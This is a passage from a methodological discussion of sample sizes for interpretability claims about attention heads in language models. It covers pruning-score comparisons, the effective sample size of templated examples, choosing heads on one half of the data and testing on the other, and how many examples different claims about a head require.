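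Choi and colleagues argue that the gradient score can overlook heads that focus on decisive words, such as those that reveal whether a film review is positive. They calculated the scores with 1, 16, 32, 64, 128, 512 and 1,024 examples and pruned the model each time. The table gives the mean accuracy over these sizes and its standard deviation, in percentage points. (The paper appears to list the deviations for Llama as fractions.)

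| Model and test | Heads pruned | Gradient score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 10% | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 92.6 ± 0.2 |
| BERT, film reviews | 30% | 90.8 ± 0.5 | 92.1 ± 0.2 |
| BERT, film reviews | 50% | 85.8 ± 2.3 | 90.3 ± 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of three tests | 10% | 51.3 ± 0.8 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of three tests | 30% | 48.4 ± 0.6 | 50.1 ± 0.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of three tests | 50% | 39.1 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 0.9 |

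Accuracy varied little across the seven sample sizes, even though one was a single example. The tables combine all the sizes, so they don't show how many examples are needed for stable results. Choi and colleagues used 32 examples for their main results.

But accuracy after pruning can be stable even when the list of heads changes. If a model can lose many different sets of heads without harm, two poor rankings may remove different heads and leave equally accurate models. This would also explain why calibration size mattered most for BERT when half of the heads were removed. So thirty-two examples may be enough to compress a model but too few to claim that a particular head is important.

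The combined score's advantage is also hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each task and pruning level, and values close to 1 reproduce the gradient score, so tuning alone could give the combined score an advantage. The combined score also protects any head with concentrated attention from pruning, including the often dispensable heads that focus on the first token.

### A thousand copies of one template

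All the sample sizes so far assume independent examples. Researchers often write one sentence, such as the one about Mary and John at the store, and produce a thousand versions by changing the names. The result can be very precise, but it supports a claim only about that template.

With several templates, researchers can estimate how much independent evidence they have. If there are $k$ templates with $m$ examples each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the head's effect lies between templates, the effective number of examples is

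$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten templates, 100 examples of each, and $\rho = 0.2$, the 1,000 examples are worth about 48 independent ones. Adding more examples of the same ten templates cannot raise this above 50. A thousand examples from a thousand different templates would be worth 1,000. The same problem affects Patel and colleagues' retrieval tests, which reused three needle sentences.

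Even the wording of an instruction can affect how useful heads are. Song and colleagues placed the same instruction before every text, asking the model to find evidence that would lead to the next document. When they asked about punctuation and sentence structure instead, with the other settings fixed, the share of relevant documents their system found fell from 95.8 to 83.2 percent on one dataset. A more general instruction to find relevant information lowered it only to 93.3 percent. The heads' usefulness therefore depended on how the wording changed, and testing more examples with the original instruction could not have shown this.

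A head's score can include how consistently the head matters across tests. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose which heads of Qwen3-1.7B should keep full attention and which could use a form that needs less computation. They measured each head's importance by swapping in its output from a matching prompt with a different answer, then averaging the effect over a small set of such pairs. They multiplied this importance by the share of tests in which the head's effect passed a threshold. A head with an importance of 0.2 that passes all four tests therefore scores 0.2, higher than the 0.125 for a head with an importance of 0.5 that passes only one.

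This favours heads with broad functions, which suits Tan and colleagues' aim of keeping a model generally capable. It could work against a search for semantic roles, since a head that matters only for pronouns should fail tests without them. The examples used to test such a head have to vary within its function, with different names, distances and sentence structures.

A new dataset tests a claim more broadly than new examples from the same dataset, but the two datasets can still be similar. Le and colleagues found that about 27 of their top 29 retrieval heads were the same for books, music and local businesses, but the task was always to predict a rating from reviews. Michel and colleagues' comparisons also kept the task the same. More examples of any kind can't remove the variation between fits or training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the fits or runs.

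### Choosing heads on one half and testing on the other

The highest score among many noisy ones is usually too high. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any real effect on accuracy, but removing each one changes 5 percent of the answers at random. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of each measured change in accuracy is about 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, removing the head that looks most important will appear to lower accuracy by about 1.9 points on average.

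Researchers can avoid this by choosing heads on one half of the examples and measuring their effects on the other, as Huang did. On the second half, the average effect of the chosen head would be zero, as it should be. Splitting the data also reduces the correction for multiple tests, because researchers who choose five heads on the first half need to correct for only five tests on the second. Detecting the 1-point loss then takes about 5,800 examples in the second half instead of 9,700, though the first half must still be large enough to pick out the right heads.

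The two halves shouldn't contain near-copies of each other. If the same template appears in both with different names, a head that responds to some quirk of the template will pass in both. Putting each template in only one half is safer, and taking the test examples from another source is safer still. Du and colleagues came close to this by choosing their heads on examples from a training collection and testing their method on three separate benchmarks.

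### What different claims require

Between 100 and 500 examples often seem to be enough to rank the strongest heads on one task. Researchers can check this by ranking the heads again on fresh examples and counting how many stay at the top. Sorting heads into broad types may need no more examples than that. *Head-Aware KV Cache Compression for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided the heads of an image generator into those that follow spatial position and those that focus on particular tokens, and reported that heads kept their type across different images.

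A claim that a head has a small effect needs thousands of examples if accuracy is the measure, and more if researchers found the head by searching through all the heads. Before the main test, researchers can run a short pilot study to get rough values for the shares of answers broken and repaired, or for the spread of the log-probability, and put these into the formulas.

To show that a head has a specific semantic role, such as resolving pronouns, a study must show that removing the head hurts that task, and hurts it more than other tasks. Suppose removing a head breaks 22 percent of answers about pronouns and 12 percent of answers about verb agreement, and repairs 2 percent of each. About 40 examples would show that the head matters for pronouns. Showing that it matters more for pronouns than for verb agreement would take about 260 examples of each task, because the difference is only 10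 points and both measurements are noisy. The examples also need varied wording, including sentences in which the nearest name is the wrong answer, so that a head that relies only on position would fail.

The hardest claim to support is that a head has no role. With 100 examples, a test would miss the 1-point loss in the first calculation about 93 percent of the time, so a nonsignificant result is very weak evidence for it. Researchers need to state the largest effect they would ignore and show that the real effect is smaller. If a head has no average effect but removing it changes 5 percent of answers, ruling out an effect of 1 point in either direction takes about 4,300 examples at 80 percent power.

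Even then, the head might have a function that those examples don't test. If one text in a thousand requires the function, a random sample needs about 3,000 texts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If a backup head completely takes over the function when the first head is pruned, adding more examples won't reveal it.
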